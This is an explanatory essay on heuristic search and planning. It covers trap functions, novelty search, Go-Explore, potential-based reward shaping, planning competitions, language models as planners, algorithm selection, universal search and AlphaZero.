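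Suppose a hill climb sets five switches by repeatedly making the single change that raises the score most. The score is highest, at 5, when all five are on, but otherwise it rises as switches are turned off. If two switches are on, the score is 2. Turning one off gives 3 and turning another on gives 1, so the climb turns off both, one after the other. It then stops, because any single change would lower the score. If four switches are on, turning on the last one gives 5 and turning one off gives only 1, so the climb finds the best setting. Of the 32 settings, five have four switches on and one has all five on, so the climb succeeds from 6 of the 32 starting points.

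When ten of these rows are scored together, the best total is 50. The climb reaches it only if every row starts with at least four switches on, which has a probability of (6/32)^10, or about 5 in 100 million. Restarting from random settings until a climb succeeds would take about 19 million climbs of roughly 1,000 tries each, or 19 billion tries. Trying settings blindly would take far more, about 560 trillion on average. The climb gains a lot because each row adds to the total separately, even though the climb uses no information about how the switches are grouped.

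A searcher that knows which switches belong together, but not the scoring rule, can try all 32 settings of the first row while keeping the other rows fixed, keep the best setting, and move on to the next row. This takes 10 × 32 = 320 tries.

### Why mixing good solutions fails

Researchers first studied deception in genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms that also make new candidates by combining parts of good ones. These methods work well when the parts that appear in good candidates also belong to the best one, which is not the case in a trap. The table gives a row's average score when a group of its switches is all on or all off and the rest are random.

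| Switches considered | Average if all are on | Average if all are off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Any group of fewer than five switches looks better when off than when on. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, also built functions with many wrong answers that attract the search. In their six-switch version, the best settings are all on and all off, but average scores lead the search toward the twenty settings with exactly three on. Adding switches increases the number of wrong answers, while the number of right ones stays at two.

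A genetic algorithm can also lose a correct part of a solution. Qiao (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, gives an example with three rows of three switches, where a row scores 3 if all its switches are on and otherwise 2 minus the number on. The candidate 111 011 011 scores 3. If the algorithm copies 000 000 into the first two rows, the total rises to 4, so it accepts the change and loses the correct row, 111. If it copied one row at a time, it would keep the 111, because replacing it with 000 lowers the total.

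Qiao compares a method that knows the true rows with one that only flips random bits. For m rows of k switches, the upper bounds on the number of tries grow in proportion to m³ · 2^k and (mk)^k · ln m, respectively. For ten rows of five switches, these expressions equal 32,000 and about 720 million. They leave out constant factors, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. An upper bound also can't prove that a method is slow. But the problem is hard for random flipping, because all five switches of an all-off row must be flipped in the same step.

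*iBOA* (2008) describes an algorithm that isn't given the rows but works out from the scores which bits depend on each other. On rows of five bits, the number of tries grew roughly as n^1.43, where n is the total number of bits. A simpler algorithm that kept statistics on each bit separately couldn't solve problems of 20 bits or more, even with extremely large populations. The experimenters tuned iBOA's main setting for each problem size, and the count of tries excludes that tuning.

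An algorithm that has learned the rows can also estimate many scores instead of measuring them. *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* reports that this cut the number of real tries by a factor of more than 53 in tests on the ten-row trap. These results depend on each row having few switches. If all fifty switches formed a single trap, the averages would favour turning switches off until the algorithm happened to sample the one setting with every switch on.

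### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Trap functions are artificial, but deception also occurs in more natural problems. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them and you have to push them together first.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that detected the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections.

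In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal in a straight line. In another, called novelty search, it scored higher the farther its robot finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, both current robots and an archive of earlier ones. A third assigned scores at random. The versions were otherwise identical, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal.

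| Maze | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

Even in the medium maze, rewarding progress took about three times as many robots to solve the maze as rewarding novelty, 56,334 against 18,274 on average. In the hard maze, it did no better than assigning random scores. That maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot stuck in one of them scored higher than a robot that had started along the true route, which first leads away from the goal. (The paper gives three successes for progress in one passage and four in a later one, but the conclusion is the same either way.) Lehman and Stanley found a similar though smaller effect with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, rewarding novelty produced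 robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for rewarding distance.

Novelty search worked in the maze because there were few distinct places to finish. A vast number of networks leave the robot in the same corner, and the search counts them all as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tested the effect of this grouping by laying a grid over the maze and treating all finishing points in a square as the same. The search slowed noticeably only when the grid was as coarse as two by two or four by four, and even then it usually solved the maze. When they instead grouped robots that finished equally far from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because this put dead ends together with places on the true route.

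When two of the maze's outer walls were removed, a robot could do something new just by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction, and novelty search lost its advantage. It succeeded in five of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the two successes of objective-based search. Later researchers also found no advantage in selecting for novelty alone on a task with a much larger range of possible solutions.

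Novelty search also needs someone to decide what counts as a different behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that this takes prior knowledge of which features of behaviour affect success, though not of how they affect it. They argue that grouping two candidates helps if their descendants have similar chances of succeeding, and can hurt if they don't. The finishing point is a sensible feature for a robot that has to reach a place, but a poor one for a robot that has to trace a figure of eight, because a perfect figure of eight ends where it began. So novelty search can depend on a choice that suits the goal, even though it ignores progress towards that goal.

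In both versions the objective was to reach the goal, and both programs checked every robot to see whether it had done so. They differed in their heuristic, the rule for deciding which robots to build on. Lehman and Stanley blame the failures on pursuing the objective itself, but straight-line distance was a bad heuristic for this maze combined with this kind of search. The same heuristic would do much less harm to a planner with a map, because the planner would explore the dead end, find no way through, and go back to the next most promising junction.

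### Rewards that almost never come

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, became the standard test of sparse rewards. The player explores an underground temple and scores nothing until reaching a key, which takes a long series of precise moves past deadly hazards. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program had learned to play many Atari games well from the screen and the score, but it scored zero on this one.

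Suppose a level requires 20 correct moves in a row, each chosen from four, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. Random play succeeds about once in a trillion (4^20) attempts. A search that looks only at the score gets no guidance until it finds the whole sequence.

Now suppose the search saves every new place it reaches and can return there. Each time, it picks one of the saved places at random and tries a random move. When it has saved k places, the chance that it picks the furthest one and then the right move is 1/k × 1/4, so the next advance takes 4k tries on average. The total for k from 1 to 20 is 840 tries.

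Go-Explore works on this principle. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one, usually by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there. It then trains a neural network on the best games it has found, so that the network can play without relying on an exact replay. Go-Explore groups screens into cells and treats all the screens in a cell as the same place. A basic version groups screens that look alike when shrunk to a tiny image.

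The results improved greatly when the designers supplied some knowledge of the game. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports a mean score of 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge with such knowledge, far above the score without it. In *First return, then explore* (2020), the cells for this game recorded the room, the player's coordinates, the level and the keys held. The trained networks scored 1,731,645 on average, about 150 times the previous record. In Pitfall, another Atari game with few rewards, the search discovered all 255 rooms with cells that recorded only the room and coordinates.

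This knowledge was easy to provide. It specifies that position and keys matter to the search while, for example, the exact phase of an animation doesn't, but it doesn't include the treasure's location. Searching for a certain animation phase would require different cells.

The search phase also found playthroughs with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games that the researchers tried, so the method isn't limited to one game. But these conditions are favourable, because the worlds are small, people designed the games to be playable, and a simulator can return to a saved moment any number of times. In the 20-move level, the figure of 840 tries also depends on mistakes leading back to the start. If every mistake led to a new-looking place instead, the archive could grow to more than a trillion places, and saving them would help very little. Novelty search had the same problem when the outer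 walls were removed.

### Extra rewards that don't change the goal

A designer can also make a sparse objective easier by adding rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. Badly chosen rewards change which behaviour earns the most. If a robot gets a point for every metre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn points forever by going back and forth.

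In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards are safe. Suppose an agent moves from state to state and maximises its total reward, with each step's reward counting a little less than the last, by a factor γ below 1. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with some limit on how large these numbers can be. For a move from s to s′, add the reward

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

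Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so over an endless journey the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀). This total is the same whatever the agent does, so adding it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Conversely, any extra reward that doesn't have this form changes the best behaviour in some environment with some original reward.

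If the potential is minus the distance to the destination, a robot gains about a point for each metre it moves closer and loses about a point for each metre it moves away, so going back and forth no longer raises its score.

The theorem allows any potential, including useless ones. If each station's potential in the rail network were minus the number of rides to Ashby, a learner heading for Ashby would get a helpful signal at every station. If its destination changed to Brill, the theorem guarantees that going to Brill would still be the best behaviour, but the extra rewards would keep drawing the learner towards Ashby while it was finding this out. The most useful potential is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. Kistemaker and Whiteson similarly argue that rewarding intermediate steps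 in evolutionary search is feasible only with strong prior knowledge.

The theorem also concerns which behaviour is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. Without the discount γ, the rewards for getting closer to a goal add up to how much closer the agent is at the end than at the start. This total ranks robots exactly as Lehman and Stanley's progress score did. The best possible robots in the hard maze were still those that reached the goal, but in 37 of 40 runs the evolutionary algorithm never found one.

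### Objective or method?

Hill climbing fails on the ten-row trap, but it succeeds every time if the search goes down first. The search repeatedly makes the change that lowers the total most, until no change lowers it further. Every row then has exactly four switches on and scores 0. Next, the search climbs. In each row, turning on the last switch gains 5 points and any other change gains 1, so the climb turns on all the remaining switches. The whole search takes about 1,400 tries and uses no knowledge of the rows.

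*Optimization by Pairwise Linkage Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted / Back Mixing* (2018) says it is well known that a search can solve such traps efficiently only if it detects the rows and preserves them while mixing candidates. That may be right for methods that mix candidates, but going down first does neither. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes deceptive functions as designed to thwart the mechanism that genetic algorithms rely on, and results on them reveal little about methods that work differently. By the no-free-lunch theorem, going down first must do worse than climbing on other objectives.

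So whether an objective is deceptive depends on the search method. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, switching to another black-box method doesn't help, and only another source of information would.

How hard it is to find a sparse reward can depend on what the agent observes along the way. The 20-move level gives a reward only at the end, but the player can see how far it has got, and a method that uses this needs hundreds of tries instead of a trillion. A lock with 20 four-position wheels has an equally rare reward but gives no sign of progress until every wheel is right, so neither seeking novelty nor returning to saved positions would help to open it.

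An agent that knows its full objective can turn on all fifty switches at once, so the trap function can't deceive it. But knowing the objective doesn't always reveal the steps towards it. The maze robots had a compass pointing at the goal, yet the obvious measure of their progress still favoured robots that went into dead ends.

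## How much does a planner lose by knowing nothing about its domain?

The robots in the hard maze needed a better measure of progress than straight-line distance, and someone who understood the maze would have had to supply it. Automated planning, a branch of AI research that goes back to the STRIPS system of 1971, tries to do without such help. A general planner takes a description of a problem, which may be new to it, and derives its own heuristic. Competitions since 1998 have compared general planners, sometimes alongside programs tailored to a domain, which is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, such as delivering parcels by truck. The comparisons with tailored programs measure how much performance a planner loses by being general.

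### Working out a heuristic from the description

Planners usually read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which extends the STRIPS notation that Bylander studied. One file lists the kinds of fact that can hold in the domain and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Another file lists the objects, starting facts and goal of a particular problem.

Suppose the towns of Ashby, Brill and Corley lie along one road in that order. A truck is in Ashby, a parcel is in Corley, and the goal is to get the parcel to Ashby. The truck can drive between neighbouring towns, load the parcel when both are in the same town, and unload it in any town. The shortest plan has six actions: drive to Brill, drive to Corley, load, drive to Brill, drive to Ashby, unload.

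A general planner has no built-in knowledge of trucks, and it would treat the problem the same way if the file called the truck "x7". But the file lists the facts that each action adds and deletes. Driving from Ashby to Brill, for example, adds "truck in Brill" and deletes "truck in Ashby". To estimate how many actions it needs, the planner ignores the deletions. The truck is then in Ashby and Brill at once, and after another drive it is in Corley too. It can load the parcel in Corley and unload it in Ashby without driving back, because it still counts as being in Ashby. That takes four actions, so the estimate is four.

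The easier problem is quick to solve because facts never stop being true. The planner can apply every possible action at once, and repeat this with the new facts until it reaches the goal. It then works backwards to pick out the actions needed to reach the goal. This doesn't always find the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but a fairly short one is good enough for an estimate.

| Truck | Parcel | Actions needed | Estimate |
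|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Corley | 6 | 4 |
| Brill | Corley | 5 | 4 |
| Corley | Corley | 4 | 4 |
| Corley | in truck | 3 | 3 |
| Brill | in truck | 2 | 2 |
| Ashby | in truck | 1 | 1 |
| Ashby | Ashby | 0 | 0 |

The estimate doesn't fall while the truck drives to Corley, because each drive out removes one drive from the easier problem's solution and adds one for the way back.

If the parcel has to go to Brill instead, the planner runs the same procedure with the new goal and again estimates a distance of four, when the true distance is five. In the rail network, the table of distances to Ashby was useless for Brill. Here the planner can make a new estimate for any goal it is given, but it has to solve the easier problem again in every state it considers.

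Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built the planner FF around this estimate. According to *The FF Planning System*, FF beat all the other fully automatic entrants at the 2000 competition. FF looks at states one action away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. It commits to that state and searches again from there. In the delivery problem it has to look three actions ahead, to the state with the parcel in the truck, and after that every step lowers the estimate.

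Later planners derive more from the same files. Fast Downward (2004) replaces separate facts such as "truck in Ashby" and "truck in Brill" with a single variable for the truck's location. It also analyses which variables depend on which. For example, the parcel's movements depend on the truck's location, but not vice versa. LAMA (2008) combines FF's estimate with landmarks, which are facts that every plan has to make true at some point, such as "parcel in truck" in the delivery problem.

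### Where the estimate misleads

*The Metric-FF Planning System*, which extends FF to problems with numbers, explains that FF's search method works well when a better state is usually nearby. Hoffmann's earlier analyses found this to be true in many standard test domains. But on a road with a hundred towns, FF's estimate would stay level for 99 drives. With only one road, the planner would have little else to try, but with many trucks and many roads it could search for a long time.

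*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested these estimates more directly, by measuring how well a close relative of FF's estimate ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans. The rank correlation averaged 0.93 over three domains, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper's own neural network, designed for the purpose and trained on other domains, got 0.40. However, the test could only include problems that a limited exhaustive search had solved, and planners need a heuristic least on those problems. In one domain, parcel delivery, counting the unmet goals did just as well.

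Dead ends are a more serious problem. A state can have a finite estimate even though no plan leads from it to the goal, and FF's main search never backtracks, so it can fail to find a plan.

In the competition domain Spanner, a man walks one way along a path to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each one breaks after tightening a single nut. With ten nuts and ten spanners, he needs every spanner. But a planner whose estimate ignores deletions also ignores the breaking, so it estimates that one spanner is enough for all ten nuts. Once he has picked up one spanner along the path, only walking on lowers the estimate, so a search that follows it leaves the other nine behind. The man can't go back for them, so the planner has to return to earlier states and choose differently. He could arrive at the gate with any of 1,024 sets of spanners, and only the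 full set is enough. With thirty spanners there are about a billion sets.

Anyone who understands Spanner can write a short program that solves its problems immediately. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the domains where a polynomial-time method can find the shortest plan. At the other extreme, the paper puts Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so probably no program is fast on every Sokoban problem, however much its designer knows about the game. A general planner may therefore do badly on Sokoban because the domain is hard, but it does badly on Spanner only because it lacks knowledge of the domain.

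### Planners with human help

At the 2002 competition, general planners ran alongside three programs that took advice from their makers. TLPlan and TALplanner searched forward from the starting state, following rules that people had written for each domain. A delivery rule, for example, might forbid a truck from leaving a town while it still carries a parcel addressed there. SHOP2 used recipes that break a task into smaller ones, such as dividing a delivery into fetching, driving and unloading the parcel.

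Long and Fox, in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report the results. The table leaves out the weaker automatic planners.

| Planner | Type | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Hand-tailored | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | Hand-tailored | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | Hand-tailored | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | Automatic | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | Automatic | 331 | 508 |
| FF | Automatic | 237 | 284 |

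The success rates understate the difference, because the 904 problems included about 400 that the organisers meant only for the hand-tailored planners, and most of these were larger than the rest. But FF solved 70 of the 76 extra problems it tried, so a general planner could sometimes keep up. The paper *SHOP2* adds that the hand-tailored planners were generally much faster than most of the automatic ones. The speeds of the three hand-tailored planners seemed to differ by no more than a polynomial, probably because their knowledge let them find solutions with very little backtracking.

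Long and Fox also wanted to know how much work the rules had taken, but they found no useful way to measure it. Testing ran for about two months, and at least one competitor said that less preparation time would have made the results significantly worse. Long and Fox point out that nobody can separate the planner's contribution from that of the rules in such a system. So the competition shows that the specialized planners were far ahead once they had been built. If the comparison also counts the effort of building them, as it arguably should for a domain nobody has worked on, the 2002 figures aren't enough to determine how large the general planners' disadvantage was.

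### Specialists and generalists since then

The 2023 competition allows a similar comparison. In its learning track, planners could train on about a hundred easy problems from each of ten domains and were then tested on ninety new ones. The organisers wrote a specialised solver for each domain as a reference for scoring. A planner's score on a problem was the cost of the reference plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or zero if it found none. Taitler and colleagues also ran two general planners that did no training, LAMA and Fast Downward Stone Soup, which runs several different methods in sequence.

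| Domain | LAMA (of 90) | Stone Soup (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Miconic (passengers in a lift) | 84.4 | 89.6 |
| Satellite (pointing instruments) | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Transport (trucks on a road network) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Sokoban | 37.7 | 39.0 |
| Spanner | 30.0 | 60.7 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 26.2 | 35.4 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 12.0 | 22.7 |

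Over all ten domains, Stone Soup scored 574 of 900 and LAMA 518. The comparison with specialised solvers is rough, because those solvers only had to provide reference plans, but it suggests a loss ranging from almost nothing to three quarters or more. The best planner that had trained scored 509, so up to 24 hours of training in each domain didn't make up for the loss.

The explanation of Spanner fits much of the pattern. A lift can always go back for a passenger, but an early mistake can be final in Floortile, where robots can't walk on tiles they have painted, and in Childsnack, where the kitchen has only so many gluten-free ingredients. An estimate that ignores deletions leaves out these risks. Dead ends can't explain the poor scores in Blocksworld, because Gupta and Nau's simple strategy of first putting every block on the table always works. But the estimate also leaves out that putting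 a block on another one covers it, so it is a poor guide to the order in which to build, and nothing in the method leads the planner to the simple strategy.

*On Solving the Rubik's Cube with Domain-Independent Planners Using Standard Representations* (Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues, 2023) names DeepCubeA, which uses a representation made for the puzzle, as the fastest Rubik's Cube solver. The paper presents the first PDDL version of the cube, written so that general planners could try it too.

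General planners have since improved a great deal. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers, testing them on 42 domains with half an hour per problem. They left out the SGPlan family because its 2008 entry had relied on knowledge of specific domains, against the rules. HSP (1998) solved 37 problems, FF (2000) solved 537, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron (2023) solved 953.

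Some old planners are still the best in a particular domain. In Scanalyzer, almost every planner solves at most 20 of the 30 problems, but System R, from 2000, solves them all. In Satellite, a 2002 planner solves about twice as many problems as recent ones.

Because different methods do well in different domains, many planners are now portfolios, which divide their time among several methods. This is a practical version of a single planner that contains an algorithm for each kind of goal. In the 2023 competition's main event for finding good plans, where the domains were new, the portfolio Scorpion Maidu won with 71.9 points. The best scores by any entrant in each of the seven domains add up to 93.0, so the winner reached 77% of that total. Most of the gap comes from Labyrinth, in which a maze changes between moves. Scorpion Maidu scored nothing there, while a planner near the bottom of the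 ranking scored 14.1. In the event for shortest plans, the winner solved 77 problems and the best results in each domain add up to 80, a loss of only 4%. All these entrants were general planners, so neither figure measures how far the winners were behind a specialist.

The organisers had entered LAMA only as a baseline, but it came fourth of 22 for plan quality and no planner beat it for speed. This suggests that progress on unfamiliar domains has been slower than the museum's totals imply.

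### Language models as planners

A language model doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it was trained on text about blocks, trucks and sandwiches but nobody has written planning rules for it. For several years, language models could hardly plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight of the competition's domains. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks or plans of more than a thousand steps. The models got the PDDL files and had to write out a plan without tools, and a separate program checked each plan. In a later revision with newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the planners Scorpion Maidu (234) and LAMA (204). OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. Of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

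They then replaced every name in the files with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes whatever a language model could infer from words like "truck". Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped to 231, GPT-5 to 152, and GPT-4.1 to zero.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
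| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |

Gemini's biggest leads are in Spanner and Childsnack, where ignoring deletions misleads a general planner most. In Blocksworld, its reasoning often used the strategy of putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding. So Gemini seems to do some of what TLPlan's makers did by hand, which was to find a method that suits the domain. In Sokoban and Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet), the classical planners are well ahead of Gemini.

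Disguising the names doesn't always hide the domain. Gemini's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had read about them. It never recognised the other four domains. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in total in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others, which is some evidence that recall isn't the main explanation for its results. The numbers are noisy, since it solved four more Transport problems with the names disguised than without.

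Other tests of disguised problems find larger effects. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) says such tests are meant to show whether models use common-sense knowledge to plan, and how much worse they plan when it is hidden. Debnath and colleagues renamed the terms in small Blocksworld problems step by step, which left the shortest plans unchanged. One language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced.

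Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked smaller open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers best. One ability covers which actions are possible and what they do, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other covers whether a goal can be reached at all and which facts every plan must pass through, and it barely improved. The tested models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest language models may not share this weakness, but it would be consistent with Gemini's trouble with Sokoban.

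Compared on equal time and memory, language models are very inefficient planners. The classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test used one processor core and at most 8 GiB of memory, and typically solved a problem within seconds if they solved it at all. DeepSeek-R1, the one open model in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB and solved 157 problems. The models also didn't guarantee a shortest plan, and classical planners are still far better at that. Gemini's results are therefore good evidence that one system can be competent in many domains, including some it doesn't recognise, but only by using resources beyond the limits set for the classical planners.

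### Which goals can a planner be given?

All these results concern goals that fit the planning language. In its simplest form, a goal is a list of facts that must or must not hold at the end. For the robot with three lamps, each lamp can be listed as on, listed as off or left out, so these lists can express only 27 of the 256 ways to score the eight lighting patterns 0 or 1. Most of the others, such as "an even number of lamps are on", can't be written without "or".

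PDDL allows "or", but many planners handle it badly. Taitler and colleagues call such features the biggest challenge of the 2023 competition. In a domain based on Slitherlink, a puzzle about drawing a closed loop, the goal included facts that must not hold. Very few planners solved any problem in that form, but planners did much better after a program rewrote the same problems without such conditions. So a general planner's performance can depend on how a goal is phrased, even when the same outcomes satisfy it.

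Goals can also involve numbers, such as having at least ten tonnes of coal. Helmert proved that planning with numbers is undecidable in general. Because the numbers can grow without limit, no program can always tell whether a plan exists. The International Planning Competition (2026) limited its numeric events to fairly simple cases, in which every numerical condition compares a weighted sum with zero.

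In some planning problems, the objective is to maximize a quantity. In one group of problems at the 2002 planning competition, the listed goals were trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a certain target by the end, but plans were scored by how much data the satellites collected on the way. FF could read this objective but wasn't built to pursue it. Its heuristic measured only the distance to the listed goals, so it met them with as few actions as it could and collected no data. MIPS collected a little after careful adjustment. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more because their developers understood how plans were scored.

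Creating new objects is also awkward for planners. In Settlers, another 2002 domain, planners had to build mines and workshops, but the planning language had no convenient way to name an object that didn't exist at the start. The organisers provided a stock of spare names, which made the problems much larger, and the automatic planners solved only 6 of the 20 between them. A planner making paperclips would do better to count them with a single number than to name each one.

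Standard planning also assumes that the result of every action is certain. The 2023 competition had a separate track, with its own language, for problems with chance events and continuous quantities. Planners had to collect rewards over time in eight domains, which ranged from racing cars to heating buildings. Of the 29 teams that registered, four qualified and one submitted a planner that the organisers could evaluate. That planner did best on 18 of the 40 problems, against 15 and 10 for two versions of the organisers' baseline. Taitler and colleagues think that one of the main obstacles was having to handle such different tasks without adjusting the method to each.

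## Can an agent learn new heuristics for each new objective, and at what cost?

General planners did badly on Spanner because they derived a misleading heuristic for it. One reply is that a general agent doesn't need to start with a good heuristic for every objective if it can make one when needed.

On this view, a general procedure makes heuristics that can be as specialised as anyone likes. The procedure might suit a great many objectives, but not every conceivable one, because learning how to learn also requires a bias. For a bounded agent, what matters is how many resources it takes to produce each new heuristic and how often the agent will use it. The agent might choose from a stock of existing methods, search through all possible programs, practise, or have a language model write the heuristic.

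### Choosing from a stock of methods

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) describes the simplest version of this kind of learning, in which an agent measures how well several algorithms do on each problem in a set, then uses the measurements to pick an algorithm for the next problem.

Much of the later work concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, and people translate planning, scheduling and design-checking problems into it, so a SAT solver can serve many objectives. But different solvers do well on different formulas. At the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 formulas, while choosing the best solver for each formula would have solved 92%.

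In *SATzilla* (2011), Xu, Hutter and colleagues describe a program that automatically chooses a solver for each formula. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, ran seven solvers on each with a limit of 1,200 seconds, and computed 48 features of each formula, such as the number of variables and how far a quick search gets. For each solver, they fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of its running time from these features. SATzilla usually tries two solvers on a new formula for a few seconds in case it is easy. If neither solves it, SATzilla computes the features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

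Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 competition. On a mixture of all the competition's categories, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver.

A chooser can't do better on any problem than the best method available to it. Xu and colleagues dropped about 32% of their 4,811 formulas from their tests because none of the seven solvers could solve them in time. People chose the formulas, the solvers and the features. According to Xu and colleagues, finding good features can't in general be automated, because it takes expert knowledge of the subject. A very different kind of objective would need its own features and solvers before a chooser could work on it.

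### Searching through all possible programs

An agent with no suitable method in stock could look for one among all possible programs. Leonid Levin's universal search does this for any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. (This is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, not the Hutter who worked on SATzilla.) The search runs every program at once, gives a program of l bits a 2^−l share of the time, and checks each output until one is correct. If some program of l bits solves the problem, the search takes at most

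2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer).

A simple variant numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets half of the steps, program 2 a quarter and program 3 an eighth, so a program that never stops can't block the others.

The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so for every kind of problem with quickly checkable answers, this one procedure is as fast as the best specialist, up to a constant. The single-planner reading also requires that constant to be modest, but for a program of only 100 bits, or about 13 characters of text, it is about 10^30. If the program takes a millisecond, the limit on the search is about 4 × 10^19 years, or roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

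If the program had 20 bits, the search would take less than 18 minutes. Each bit saved halves this limit, so the search time depends heavily on whether useful programs are short in the agent's language. A program that can call a sorting routine by name needs far fewer bits than one that has to write the routine out. Universal search has such routines only if someone has supplied them or the agent has kept them from earlier problems.

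Hutter also gives a method of his own that avoids the multiplying factor. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for one which shows that some program solves the stated problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% calculating these limits for the case at hand, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. On a problem x, it takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · time_t(x) + c.

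Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any such program, time_t(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d don't depend on x. If the limit is quick to calculate, the method is only about five times slower on large enough problems than the fastest program whose correctness and time limit can be proved.

The computation has moved into the constant c, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c would be more than 10^300 steps. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous", but notes that people have successfully used Levin search with care.

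Neither method helps with a goal like writing a moving poem, because Levin search needs a quick test of each answer and Hutter's method needs a problem defined precisely enough to use in a proof.

### Practising

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, uses one learning procedure for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it makes its heuristic. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, starting with a random network, and training then adjusts the network to lower

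(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large settings. Here z is the actual result, and π is the share of its effort that the search gave to each move. So v moves towards the real result and p moves towards the moves the search preferred. The search improves the heuristic, and the better heuristic improves the next search.

| Game | Training time | Practice games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
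|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

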